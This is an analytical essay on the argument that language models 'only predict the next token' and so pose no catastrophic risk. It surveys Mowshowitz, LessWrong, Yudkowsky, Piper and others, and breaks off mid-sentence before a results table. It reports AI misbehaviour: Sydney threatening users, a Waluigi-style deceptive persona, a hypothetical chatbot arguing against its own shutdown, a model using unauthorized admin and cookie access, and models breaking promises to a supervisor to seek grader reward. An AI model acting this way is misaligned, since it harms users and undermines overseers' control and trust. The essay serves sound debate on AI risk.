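# Zvi Mowshowitz, LessWrong and the "just next-token prediction" argument against AI risk

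## What next-token prediction is and how it became an objection to AI risk

The next-token objection is the argument that artificial intelligence cannot be very dangerous because it only predicts the next token. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The objection usually concerns large-scale dangers, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes, take control away from people or, at the extreme, cause human extinction.

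Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, treats the objection as a bad argument that people keep repeating. So do many writers on LessWrong, a discussion site where catastrophic risk from AI is a regular topic. In their replies, they assume readers have some knowledge of how a language model works, and much of the dispute depends on those details.

### Tokens, sampling and loss

Critics and builders of language models largely agree on the basic mechanism. In her lecture slides *ChatGP-why*, the linguist Emily M. Bender (2023) describes a network that takes in a sequence of words and returns the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. After "The room was", a model might give "dark" a probability of 0.12 and "empty" 0.09, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens.

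Generating text also requires sampling. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which returns new probabilities. A thousand-token essay takes a thousand such rounds, and each round depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already produced.

Interest in prediction is older than neural networks. The Hedgehog Review (2023) describes a guessing game of the mathematician Claude Shannon, who published on the predictability of printed English in 1951. A player named Mary guessed a passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 right. She went wrong at the start of "room" but then guessed the rest of "room was" without a mistake. Because what comes next is almost certain at some points in a text and hard to guess at others, a useful score for a predictor has to account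 for how much probability it placed on what came next.

That score is called the loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss in bits is −log₂ *p*. Suppose the training text is "three plus five equals eight". If a model gives "eight" a probability of 0.5 after the first four words, its loss is 1 bit. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.15 bits, and at 0.01 it is more than 6.6. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Training repeats this comparison between prediction and text an enormous number of times, each time slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss.

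This score measures agreement with the text, including its mistakes. If "eight" follows those words nine times in ten in the training data, and an incorrect "nine" follows the tenth time, a model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the correct arithmetic but has a higher average loss, 0.68 bits. The loss also depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that follows. A model could give "eight" a probability of 0.9 because it has stored a common phrase or because it adds three and five internally, and its loss when "eight" follows would be the same 0.15 bits.

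### What post-training adds

A model trained only in this way is a base model, and few members of the public have ever used one. For a 2026 column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper installed GPT-2, a small, old base model from OpenAI. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 did not answer but continued the sentence as if it were from a history book, inventing a detail about a president who resigned under fire. A better base model would have produced a more plausible continuation, but not necessarily an answer, because in ordinary text, a question is often followed by something else.

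Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, which teaches it to treat "answer in iambic pentameter" as an instruction. This stage can still use the loss described above, with different texts. Developers then switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a scoring process grades them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. On a programming task, for example, the model can write a hundred programs, and developers can run each against a set of tests and reinforce the ones that pass, even if no human has ever written them.

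After reinforcement learning, the model still produces one token at a time through the same sampling loop, but its training no longer scores it on matching a text. If it gives a token a probability of 0.9, that number doesn't necessarily estimate how often human authors would write the token there, because it also reflects which outputs earned high scores. It is fair to question whether "prediction" is still the right word, and Piper bases her reply to the objection on this question. In an agent, a surrounding program executes some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the text, so the model's tokens can move files or send messages.

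### The stochastic parrot

The best-known label for a system with nothing behind its words comes from a paper about other dangers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, count as a language model any system trained to predict strings of text. Such a system, they write, is one for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has met in its training data. It does so by probability and "without any reference to meaning", and they call it a stochastic parrot. (Stochastic means governed by chance.)

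Their reason is that a language pairs forms, such as marks on a page, with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. The coherence people find in the output therefore has to come from the readers themselves, who habitually work out what an author believes and intends, even when the text has no author.

Bender and colleagues warn of several harms in the paper, but takeover and extinction are not among them. They begin with energy use. One training experiment they cite, which included an automated search for a better network design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also question how well web data represents people. GPT-2's training data came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men. They worry that researchers chase test scores when they could be studying language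 understanding. Their other concerns include stereotypes, extremists who could fill a recruitment forum with fake members, and errors that go unnoticed because the text is fluent. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

In the 2021 paper, the absence of meaning is a cause for alarm, because fluent text that nobody meant can do harm when people take it for somebody's considered words. People who make the next-token objection accept the same description of language models but find it reassuring.

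The paper also predates ChatGPT. The largest model it lists is Google's Switch-C, from 2021, and it doesn't discuss assistants trained with heavy reinforcement learning. The label "stochastic parrot" stayed in use after those models were superseded and spread well beyond its field. The American Dialect Society chose it as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, according to *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

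### The objection in use

By June 2023, the description of models as next-token predictors was already part of the debate about AI catastrophe. In an article for the British site UnHerd, under a headline that dismissed alarm over AI as hysteria, Timandra Harkness (2023) described the inside of a model as a many-dimensional map of probabilities for the next word. She wrote that such models have no intention at all.

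Tyler Austin Harper's *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, which The Atlantic published on June 6, 2025, states the idea in a purer form. Harper calls large language models "impressive probability gadgets" that have taken in nearly the whole internet. He says they write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and will never understand anything. The blogger jsr6720 also includes the article's central passage in the reading notes *AI and the man behind the curtain*.

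That passage is about thought and understanding and contains no claim about danger, though readers can infer one. Piper points out in The Argument that the description, if true, would be grounds for dismissing both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings that AI might act against human interests. By her account, Harper himself has promoted the article as an answer to forecasts of rapid change in employment. The blogger jsr6720 thinks the description is oversimplified but close to the essential point, but he still worries about where people's private conversations end up and about machines that reinforce whatever their users already feel.

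The question became more pressing in the autumn of 2026. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set off a public argument about extinction. In that argument, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Ball rejects the extinction story mainly because he thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. His objection doesn't depend on whether language models only predict the next token.

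In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis argues that words such as "thinks" and "goals" have led people to imagine that computing machines have minds, and that talk of existential danger rests on this confusion.

### The four steps

Written out in full, the next-token objection has four steps:

1. Training: developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. Nature: so it only predicts the next token.
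3. Capability: so its abilities are limited.
4. Safety: so it is not dangerous.

Hardly anyone states all four. Harper argues from training to nature, while Lewis starts with nature and moves almost directly to safety. Each "so" depends on an unstated premise, and these premises are of different kinds. Refuting any one of them removes this reason for calm, but doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

Language models are documented to be trained on next-token prediction, but this fully describes the training only of base models. The assistants and agents people use also go through post-training. A defender of the argument can answer that post-training merely adjusts a predictor, but would need evidence that the adjustment changes little.

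Most of the difficulty in the nature step comes from the word "only", which could describe the model's output or what happens inside the model. The claim about output is true but proves little, since a chess program outputs one move at a time and may still beat every opponent. The claim about what happens inside is much stronger, and the training objective cannot establish it, because a prediction gets the same loss whether the model memorized the answer or worked it out.

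Bender's argument of principle, from earlier work with the computational linguist Alexander Koller, is that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns which forms tend to follow which, without ever seeing what the messages are about. It can keep up small talk about sunsets. Then one of the people writes that a bear is chasing her and that all she has is a stick. Bender used GPT-2 to generate the octopus's reply, which was, "You're not going to get away with this!" The reply is funny because a weak model answered badly. A stronger model could give sound advice about bears without refuting the principle.

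To take the capability step, from "it does not understand" to "it cannot do this", an objector has to show that the task requires understanding. Bender and colleagues make that harder by allowing that a large model may "manipulate linguistic form well enough to cheat its way through tests" of understanding. If so, a lack of understanding puts no obvious limit on performance, and the sensible way to find out what a system can do is to try it. Lewis credits the machines with "extraordinary computational power" and does not rely on their being weak. His article opens with a report that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website and went unnoticed for months, which he calls a serious breach.

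He denies that any of this amounts to AI escaping human control. In his view, the agent worked from human instructions, its "goals" were success conditions that engineers had specified, and the blame belongs to people, and possibly to poor software and weak security. He may well be right about responsibility, but his argument needs a further premise to show that AI is safe. That premise could be either that a catastrophe would require a machine with intentions of its own or that the people who give the instructions will keep control of what follows. Harkness's point about intention also needs such a premise, because the website was open to attack whether or not the agent intended to get in.

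An objector who proved that language models have firm limits would still have to say where those limits fall. The 2021 paper describes harms from models that could barely hold a conversation, so a limited model can still do harm. To argue that these limits prevent a takeover, the objector would have to list the abilities a takeover needs, such as long-range planning, deception or breaking into computers, and give some reason to think that a system that emits tokens will continue to lack enough of them.

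## How Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters treat the objection

Mowshowitz's numbered weekly newsletter on AI began in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft and OpenAI released a chatbot in the search engine Bing. Users learned that it was also called Sydney and posted conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. Mowshowitz's *AI #1: Sydney and Bing* (2023) collects many of these. Sydney told one user, who had published its rules, that the rules were more important than not harming him. It told another, who had asked where the new Avatar film was showing, that the year was still 2022. In a long conversation with a New York Times reporter, it said it loved him and insisted that his marriage was unhappy.

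### Two lists of bad takes

Near the end of that issue, Mowshowitz goes through what he calls bad takes on whether AI could kill everyone. He starts with Elon Musk's decision to create OpenAI, which he blames for a race with Google. He then answers the idea that several superhuman AIs would keep one another in check, David Brin's warning that the danger lies in human empathy for AI, and an OpenAI cofounder's comparison of fear of AI with fear of electric current. He writes that he has seen versions of all these takes many times, and that Sydney has merely given a new group of people a reason to repeat them.

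The next-token objection has no entry of its own there. Mowshowitz comes closest when he remarks that a classic response to talk of AI risk is to accuse the speaker of anthropomorphizing, or treating a machine as a person. Norman Lewis made that accusation in spiked three years later. But Mowshowitz makes it himself a few paragraphs after his remark, against people who thought Sydney was suffering.

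Two weeks later, in *AI #3* (2023), he made a longer list of 29 bad takes, including only those that someone had actually advocated in 2023. Next-token prediction is missing again, although two entries come close. One is "This is not the real intelligence, don't worry, we're all safe", which infers safety from the nature of the system. The other is that a language model only outputs words, and words can never hurt anyone. He replies to the second that words can persuade people to do things, and can also be code that a computer runs or instructions that operate a website. He also answers people who dismiss AI as "just math" by saying that people and the universe are just math too. These replies would work against the next-token objection with little change.

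### What Sydney's threats showed

Mowshowitz relies on next-token prediction himself when he explains Sydney. If someone asks a system trying to predict the next token how it feels, he writes, "one should not take the resulting output too seriously." He reads the New York Times interview the same way. The reporter had asked about Sydney's "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and got a list of destructive acts that included hacking into websites and spreading propaganda. Mowshowitz thinks this was a very good answer to the question of what Sydney's shadow self would be like if it had one. When the reporter asked for the names of junior employees on the project, Sydney offered Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, whose first names are the stock ones in computer science examples.

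He quotes a more careful version of the point from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Wentworth thinks it was probably a mistake to call most of Sydney's outputs misalignment, the term for an AI system that works against its developers' intentions. He separates the literal meaning of a model's words from what they imply about the model. A model can output "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any computation inside it representing the user or ways of killing the user. It can also output a sentence about its rules without having rules or knowing of any. Wentworth would expect a model to make up sentences like these. He would count a text as evidence of misalignment if it actually led someone to kill the user, or if it was optimized to have that effect, whether or not it worked, and most of Sydney's outputs were nothing like that.

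Language models can still be dangerous by Wentworth's test. Under the test, people look for harm in how a text affects its readers, and a predictor's text can affect them greatly.

The other long comment in the newsletter is by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who tried to explain why Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped this stage. His reasons were that ChatGPT was less than three months old, Microsoft wanted to release its product before Google did, and Microsoft's description of how it had trained Sydney didn't mention human feedback. He supposed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4 with some quick extra training on sample dialogues.

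Such a model would still imitate every kind of person who writes on the internet, "including all the wackiest people online". It would give normal, helpful answers in a normal conversation, but it would argue with a user who steered it towards a quarrel. Its errors would also accumulate, because each strange sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one.

Live web search made this worse. People posted Sydney's strangest outputs, Bing found the posts when someone asked Sydney about itself, and the model continued in the same manner. Gwern thought Microsoft could no longer fully undo this, because any future model that searched the web or was trained on it would encounter descriptions of the character.

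Gwern presented all this as a hypothesis, and Mowshowitz thought it was probably right. If it is, Sydney misbehaved because it was closer to a pure next-token predictor than ChatGPT was. That would be a problem for anyone who finds it reassuring that a model only predicts the next token, even though Sydney did little harm.

Mowshowitz corrected Gwern on one point. Gwern had cited Anthropic research as a sign that larger models seek power more. Mowshowitz read the research as showing that larger models more often *express* a desire for things like resources, which he calls "very different from actually pursuing such goals, or wanting anything at all."

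His strongest statement of this kind is a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen. Mowshowitz agrees that strange things might happen if developers tell a model not to reflect certain truths that many people know and write about, and then ask it to predict the next token. But he says the model isn't noticing something or "trying to slip the leash", because language models don't do those things. He would still expect "the underlying world model to keep surfacing its conclusions". So he accepts that a predictor has an internal picture of the world that affects its output against its developers' wishes, and denies only that the model is trying to do this.

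### A search engine with no goals

Later in the same issue, Mowshowitz tells a story in which a predictor takes control of the future without trying to. A search engine much like Sydney becomes the main way people look things up. It reads the whole internet in real time, and its developers have given it a personality. Its training data contain the idea that it should be friendly to people who are friendly to it and hostile to those who are hostile, and it behaves that way.

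People who praise the chatbot in public find that searches for their names return more favorable results and that their websites get more visits. Others notice, and soon companies watch what they say about the chatbot, much as they already try to rank well on Google. Criticism starts to feel risky. People expect the chatbot to become more powerful, so they want to be on good terms with it early. Eventually a movement forms, something like a religion, whose members shun its opponents.

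The chatbot, meanwhile, says that there should be rules against modifying it or shutting it down, and that it could give better answers with more computing power. It says this because someone in such a conversation probably would. In Mowshowitz's scenario, which he sums up as "All next token predictions, and humans do the rest", people soon lose effective control to a search engine that has no general intelligence, lasting goals or plan.

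He had seen a small case of the first stage in someone he quotes, who had become reluctant to criticise Bing's chatbot in public for fear that it or some later AI might hold it against them. This person knew the fear made little sense and disagreed with their own behaviour.

The story fully accepts the objection's step about the system's nature and doesn't depend on great capability. It rejects the last of the four steps, the inference from limited ability to safety. The catastrophe doesn't require a machine with its own intentions, and it happens even though nobody gives the system a harmful instruction. Lewis's argument about human responsibility would still hold, because people do all the damage, but that wouldn't keep anyone safe.

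Anyone who claims that a next-token predictor *cannot* threaten human control has to explain why the story is impossible. The story does little to refute the weaker claim that such a threat is unlikely, and Mowshowitz himself says he puts little probability on this scenario or anything remotely like it. Its weakest point is that nobody intervenes in time. Microsoft limited Sydney to five messages per conversation and fifty per day soon after the bad publicity, and Mowshowitz thought that shutting it down would have worked fine if things had gone further. For the story to work, the system must be too popular or too useful to switch off by the time people see the problem.

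Before telling the story, he warns that it is "not the real risk in the room". The risk he has in mind comes from goal-pursuing systems much more capable than Sydney, and he bases it on two ideas common on LessWrong. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence can have any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent reasons to keep itself running, stop people from changing its goals, and gather resources and power. An agent that is good at choosing actions for their effects on the world would therefore come into conflict with people by default.

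All of this is about what a capable system pursuing goals would do, not about next-token prediction. It leaves open whether training on text, with or without further training, produces such a system. Mowshowitz allows for that in *AI #3*, where he lists as one hopeful possibility that people might build very intelligent systems that don't pursue goals in this way.

In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz quotes at length the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who raised nearly the same question by asking what ChatGPT's goal is. Aaronson said the goal could be described as being friendly and helpful, as minimizing loss in predicting the next token, as both, or as neither. He suggested that it might be just as hard to describe powerful AIs as pursuing a single goal. He put the chance that the current AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%.

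Mowshowitz rejects this entirely. He argues that a system with two goals, scored by the lower of the two results, has one goal with a more complicated scoring function. This is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the system is trying to maximize a score, which Aaronson was questioning. A network that training has shaped to lower its loss need not have lowering the loss as a goal. Mowshowitz makes a stronger point when he asks what Aaronson's "partial" or "malleable" goals would mean in practice, because Aaronson doesn't describe a system that has them. He says that even if he granted Aaronson's assumptions, he would put the risk at perhaps 25%.

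### From prediction to Waluigi

*AI #3* also contains Mowshowitz's most detailed argument based on next-token prediction. The argument is his summary of a long LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo on what Nardo calls the Waluigi effect. Luigi is a good-natured character in Nintendo's video games, and Waluigi is his nasty counterpart. In the argument, Luigi stands for the helpful assistant that developers want, and Waluigi stands for its opposite.

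The argument begins with the claim that a model must simulate the source of a text to predict its next token. The model estimates how likely it is that each kind of person or process wrote the text. Its developers' instructions are part of that text and have no special authority, since the training data are full of false assurances. The film *Fargo*, for example, opens by falsely claiming to be based on a true story. If the instructions describe an assistant named Alice who has an IQ of 6,000 and never lies, the most likely explanation is that the text is fiction, so the model continues it as fiction.

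The second part concerns how easy it is to describe a villain. Defining helpfulness or honesty takes a lot of information, but once a text has described a helpful and honest character (Luigi), describing the reverse (Waluigi) takes very little more. Mowshowitz writes this as K(Waluigi | Luigi) << K(Waluigi), where K is the length of the shortest full description.

Stories also contain many villains who act like heroes until the plot exposes them. Good behaviour therefore fits both characters, but a slip is much more likely to come from the villain. Suppose a model gives Luigi a probability of 95% and Waluigi 5%. If Waluigi says something revealing in one answer out of ten and Luigi does so in one out of ten thousand, a single revealing answer raises Waluigi's probability to about 98%. The model then predicts more villainous text, which is further evidence for the villain. This would explain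 why Sydney turned hostile so quickly and rarely turned back.

Mowshowitz also says that no amount of good behaviour can prove that a character is Luigi, which overstates the case. With the numbers above, twenty harmless answers would reduce the probability of Waluigi from 5% to about 0.6%. Good behaviour would be no evidence only if Waluigi never slipped, and then nothing would reveal him. A weaker asymmetry remains, because one slip after those twenty answers would raise the probability of Waluigi to more than 85%.

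The first premise is the most doubtful, because a model can predict some texts from stored phrases without simulating the writer. When Mowshowitz polled his followers on the simulator theory, only 25% accepted it, although the wording put some of them off. Some who voted no agreed that a model would in practice simulate whatever it needed for its predictions. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, another LessWrong post, gives a counterexample in which a model, writing as characters known for their honesty, reviewed films that don't exist. A faithful simulation of an honest character would presumably have admitted that it had never heard of the film. The simpler description, that the model outputs whatever would probably follow in its training data, explains the reviews better.

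Even the weaker version makes it harder to infer what a system is from how it was trained. If predicting a liar's next sentence sometimes requires a working model of how liars behave, then "only predicting" includes much of what people fear about AI. The argument doesn't settle whether a system that can write a convincing schemer will itself scheme.

The argument ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters reward answers that look like Luigi's, but a deceptive Waluigi gives the same answers, so training favours both. Mowshowitz concludes that if the theory is correct, this method can't solve the problem and may make Waluigi better at hiding. He cites findings by Perez and colleagues that some worrying statements, such as a wish not to be shut down, become more common with larger models and more feedback training. This appears to be the research on which he had corrected Gwern,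 and the same caution applies. The findings show which characters appear in the output, but not that a system is pursuing anything.

The theory also may not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning, because its simulator premise rests on training to match existing text. After enough feedback training, a model's output may no longer depend on who could have written the conversation. Mowshowitz had given a simpler reason for concern in *AI #1* that doesn't need the theory. He argued that feedback training is better at making a system produce what raters like to hear than at making its internal workings what people want, so a sufficiently intelligent system would end up lying to its raters. That concern grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, whereas the Waluigi argument is strongest for a model like Sydney that has had little or none.

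### Complaints from 2026

By February 2026, Mowshowitz was complaining about broader habits of argument. *AI #155* (2026), from the week of two new models by Anthropic and OpenAI, opens with his frustration at people who keep moving the goalposts on both capability and safety. He says they call a development science fiction, or say nobody would be stupid enough to allow it. When it happens, everyone shrugs, and they pick something else that they say will never happen.

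Mowshowitz returns to this in a passage on jobs, where he responds to Ankit Maloo. Maloo had argued that AI will never replace human experts in adversarial work because it has no world model of the people it deals with, so opponents can probe it and exploit what they find. Mowshowitz answers that such failures come from using the system badly. More generously, he attributes part of the disagreement to the two sides often talking about different tasks. He writes that AI couldn't yet be a lawyer in the full sense, but it could do more and more of the separate tasks of a lawyer's work.

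These complaints are relevant to the capability step. If people have repeatedly concluded from the nature of language models that they couldn't do some task, and models then did it, that kind of inference deserves less trust. The charge of moving goalposts works best against critics who named a task in advance. It doesn't apply to Harper, who claims that language models will never understand anything but gives no test that a model could pass.

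It is unclear whether Mowshowitz ever responded directly to Piper's article in The Argument or to Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Around the time of Alexander's article, Mowshowitz criticized related attitudes. In *AI #156 Part 2* (2026), he complains that when he talks about what AI will do, people respond as if it could only ever do what it does now. A week later, in *AI #157* (2026), he writes that there is essentially no hope of a reasonable response to AI, even on everyday concerns, if people can't get past the view that it will forever be "only a mere tool".

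### Are his two uses of the fact consistent?

Mowshowitz discounts Sydney's threats because the system predicts tokens, yet he has no patience with people who conclude from what AI is that it must be safe. On the most favourable reading, he is separating the question of whether a sentence such as "I want to be human" reflects something inside the system from the question of what the system can do. When an actor on stage announces a murder, the audience learns nothing about whether he is planning one or could commit one. If Sydney's threats are weak evidence of hostility, an assistant's promise to be helpful and harmless is equally weak evidence of good intentions, which people who find next-token prediction reassuring tend to forget.

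The case against him rests on the remark about the leash, where he says that trying to escape is not something language models do. This is a claim about their nature, not about the reliability of what they say about escaping, and the only support he offers is a description of how they produce text. The next-token objection relies on the same inference from training to nature. The remark also fits badly with *AI #3*, in which a predictor simulates characters, some of them schemers. If such a character's words can run as code, a language model could take steps to escape even though nothing beneath the character wants to. Mowshowitz could reply that the attempt would then belong to the character and not to the model, but that distinction would be of little help to anyone trying to contain the model.

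Mowshowitz is consistent about feelings and threats, but his reasons don't fully support the leash remark, which was at most a fair description of the chatbots of early 2023. In *AI #176 Part 1* (2026) he describes a pattern in which Fable, an Anthropic model, uses access that its users didn't know it had. One user asked for a copy of a website and found that the model had apparently logged into the site's unsecured administration page to take screenshots of the layout. Another was about to fill in a login token when the model offered to extract it from his browser's cookies. Mowshowitz calls the examples he has seen harmless in practice but increasingly unsettling. Neither of these two cases was an escape attempt, because the model was working on its assigned task. But by Wentworth's standard, these actions are better evidence about a system than anything Sydney wrote about itself.

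## Three replies to the objection, from Yudkowsky, Piper and Alexander

Mowshowitz mostly dealt with the next-token objection in passing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kelsey Piper and Scott Alexander answered it directly. Yudkowsky disputed the step about what the models can do, Piper the step about how they are trained, and Alexander the step about what they are.

### Yudkowsky on why prediction can be harder than writing

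Many people who take the capability step reason that a model trained on human text can be no smarter than the smartest person who wrote some of it. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for two decades, answered them in 2023 with an example about prime numbers. He supposed that somewhere on the internet there is a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves.

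For example, a writer multiplies 83 by 97 and writes "8051, 83, 97". A predictor reading from left to right sees 8051 first and has to assign a probability to the next number. To be confident that it is 83, the predictor has to factor 8051. If it tried the primes in order, it would need 23 divisions to reach 83, while the writer needed only one multiplication.

A predictor that has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next, and divides its probability evenly among all 21, has a loss of about 4.4 bits at that point. One that can factor the product has a loss close to zero. A computer can also instantly multiply primes with hundreds of digits, but factoring the result is so hard that much of the world's encryption relies on that difficulty. Yudkowsky didn't expect any GPT model to manage it. He wanted to show that a predictor can keep lowering its loss long after it has matched the writer's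 ability.

Ordinary text contains milder cases. Scientists who write up an experiment only report what they measured, but a predictor has to forecast the result. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about them.

In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Daniel Reeves (2026) gives a medical example that he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes on patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor records both. A model predicting the word "fever" could guess it because coughs and fevers often appear together. But to predict many such notes accurately, it would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. Reeves concludes only that there is "no clear ceiling"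 on how smart such a model could get.

### How far the argument reaches

The examples show that performance on the task isn't capped at human level, but as several of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, they don't show that training gets anywhere near the maximum. One reader described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message can still easily win a third of the games. Similarly, a model can reach a reasonably low loss on internet text without solving the hardest parts.

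Training may also do little to teach a model to solve such problems. Suppose that one token in a billion in the training text is a prime factor from a list like Yudkowsky's. Learning to factor would then lower the average loss by about four billionths of a bit. Training favours whatever lowers the average loss most easily, and for a long time that will be grammar, common facts and style.

Another reader argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to predict human moves, and that Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would crush it. Someone replied that texts often give the outcome first, so one could write "White wins this game" at the top and let the model predict the winner's moves. That would favour the better moves among those that people play, but it wouldn't lead the model to moves that no person would consider. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for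 text that records what happened in the world, such as laboratory results and case notes, than for text that records people's choices, since a model that perfectly predicts a mediocre choice still produces a mediocre choice.

The case notes have a related problem. Suppose a base model had worked out the disease. Given the opening of a medical opinion from that year, it would continue with what a doctor would have written then, reflecting the doctor's ignorance. Its better theory would show up in its predictions of what happened to patients, but developers might need to train it further to get it to state that theory as advice.

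### The mathematics results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether AI is limited to what people have written, because nobody has written down their solutions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz recalls that language models used to be strangely bad at mathematics and that people gloated about it.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with new results on ten problems in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The tokens used to find the solutions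 cost about $2,000 in total.

The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One of the problems was Barnette's conjecture in graph theory. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Jake Boggan, who had worked on the conjecture on and off for 24 years and was sad to hear that it was solved.

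These results are strong evidence that AI is not limited to recombining human text, at least if "recombining" is meant in a restrictive sense. Reeves reports that, according to the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, AI can solve a problem by grinding through a very long proof, by connecting ideas from different fields, or by constructing a whole new theory. The Erdős result came from connecting ideas. Mathematicians make many of their own discoveries that way, so if it counts as recombination, no one should be reassured that AI can only recombine.

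It is harder to say how much of this ability came from next-token prediction. In 2025, an OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, under competition conditions and without tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called it "a next-word prediction machine" in a post that Willison quotes. But OpenAI credited its performance partly to advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. The two statements are compatible, because Bubeck was describing how the model produces its output and OpenAI was describing how it trained the model.

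The same problem affects the 2026 results. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* includes an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar point about the Erdős result. Newport noted that OpenAI had tuned the model to reason at length in writing before it answers, which gives it something like a memory. If the October model was also trained with reinforcement learning, its papers show what a system that emits tokens can do, but they cannot show that prediction alone would have been enough. They would then support Yudkowsky's conclusion without confirming his explanation.

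### Piper on what happens after prediction

Piper bases her reply on that further training. In The Argument, she calls the claim that AI merely predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for statements that are rarely technically false but mislead well-informed readers.

When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter" to her question for GPT-2 about the president in 1880, GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of the text and described a Mrs. Taylor who had buried a question among some old documents. Anthropic's assistant Claude wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. When Piper asked for a critique, Claude identified "Rutherford" as having the wrong stress pattern for the line.

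The comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training because GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than Claude, which Piper partly concedes. A large modern base model would very likely name Hayes if the question followed a page of quiz questions and answers. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

Her other example is that an assistant will write surprising, improbable text on request. She asks how it could do this if it could only produce the most likely next token. But after a request for a surprising sentence, a surprising sentence is the likely continuation, so a good predictor would write one too.

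One of Piper's commenters replied that Harper was right. The commenter argued that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts its predictions, and that almost all the information is in the base model. Piper had written that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the work done after the base model is trained. Both could be right, because a model can contain information that it rarely uses well.

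The "shifts" the commenter describes can also greatly change what a model can do. If a task takes fifty steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 200 attempts. If post-training raises the figure for each step to 99.5%, the model will succeed more than three times in four. Each prediction has shifted by less than ten percentage points, but a system that almost always failed has become usable. The commenter also doubted that the model was useful, having spent so long hunting for bugs in a feature Claude wrote that using it saved no time. That is a reasonable complaint about the product, but it doesn't depend on whether the product is called a next-token predictor.

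Piper suggests a more accurate description, in which assistants interpret a text and look for the response that will get "the highest approval from their creators". She notes that this is less catchy and less reassuring than "predicting the next word".

### What reinforcement learning can add

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, shows why it might be less reassuring. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what people want or to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that rates its answers. The two are hard to tell apart because a model behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader rewards what people want.

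They therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They took earlier and later saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

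This extra training used ordinary next-token prediction. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, on a programming task that it could complete only by using the tool. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

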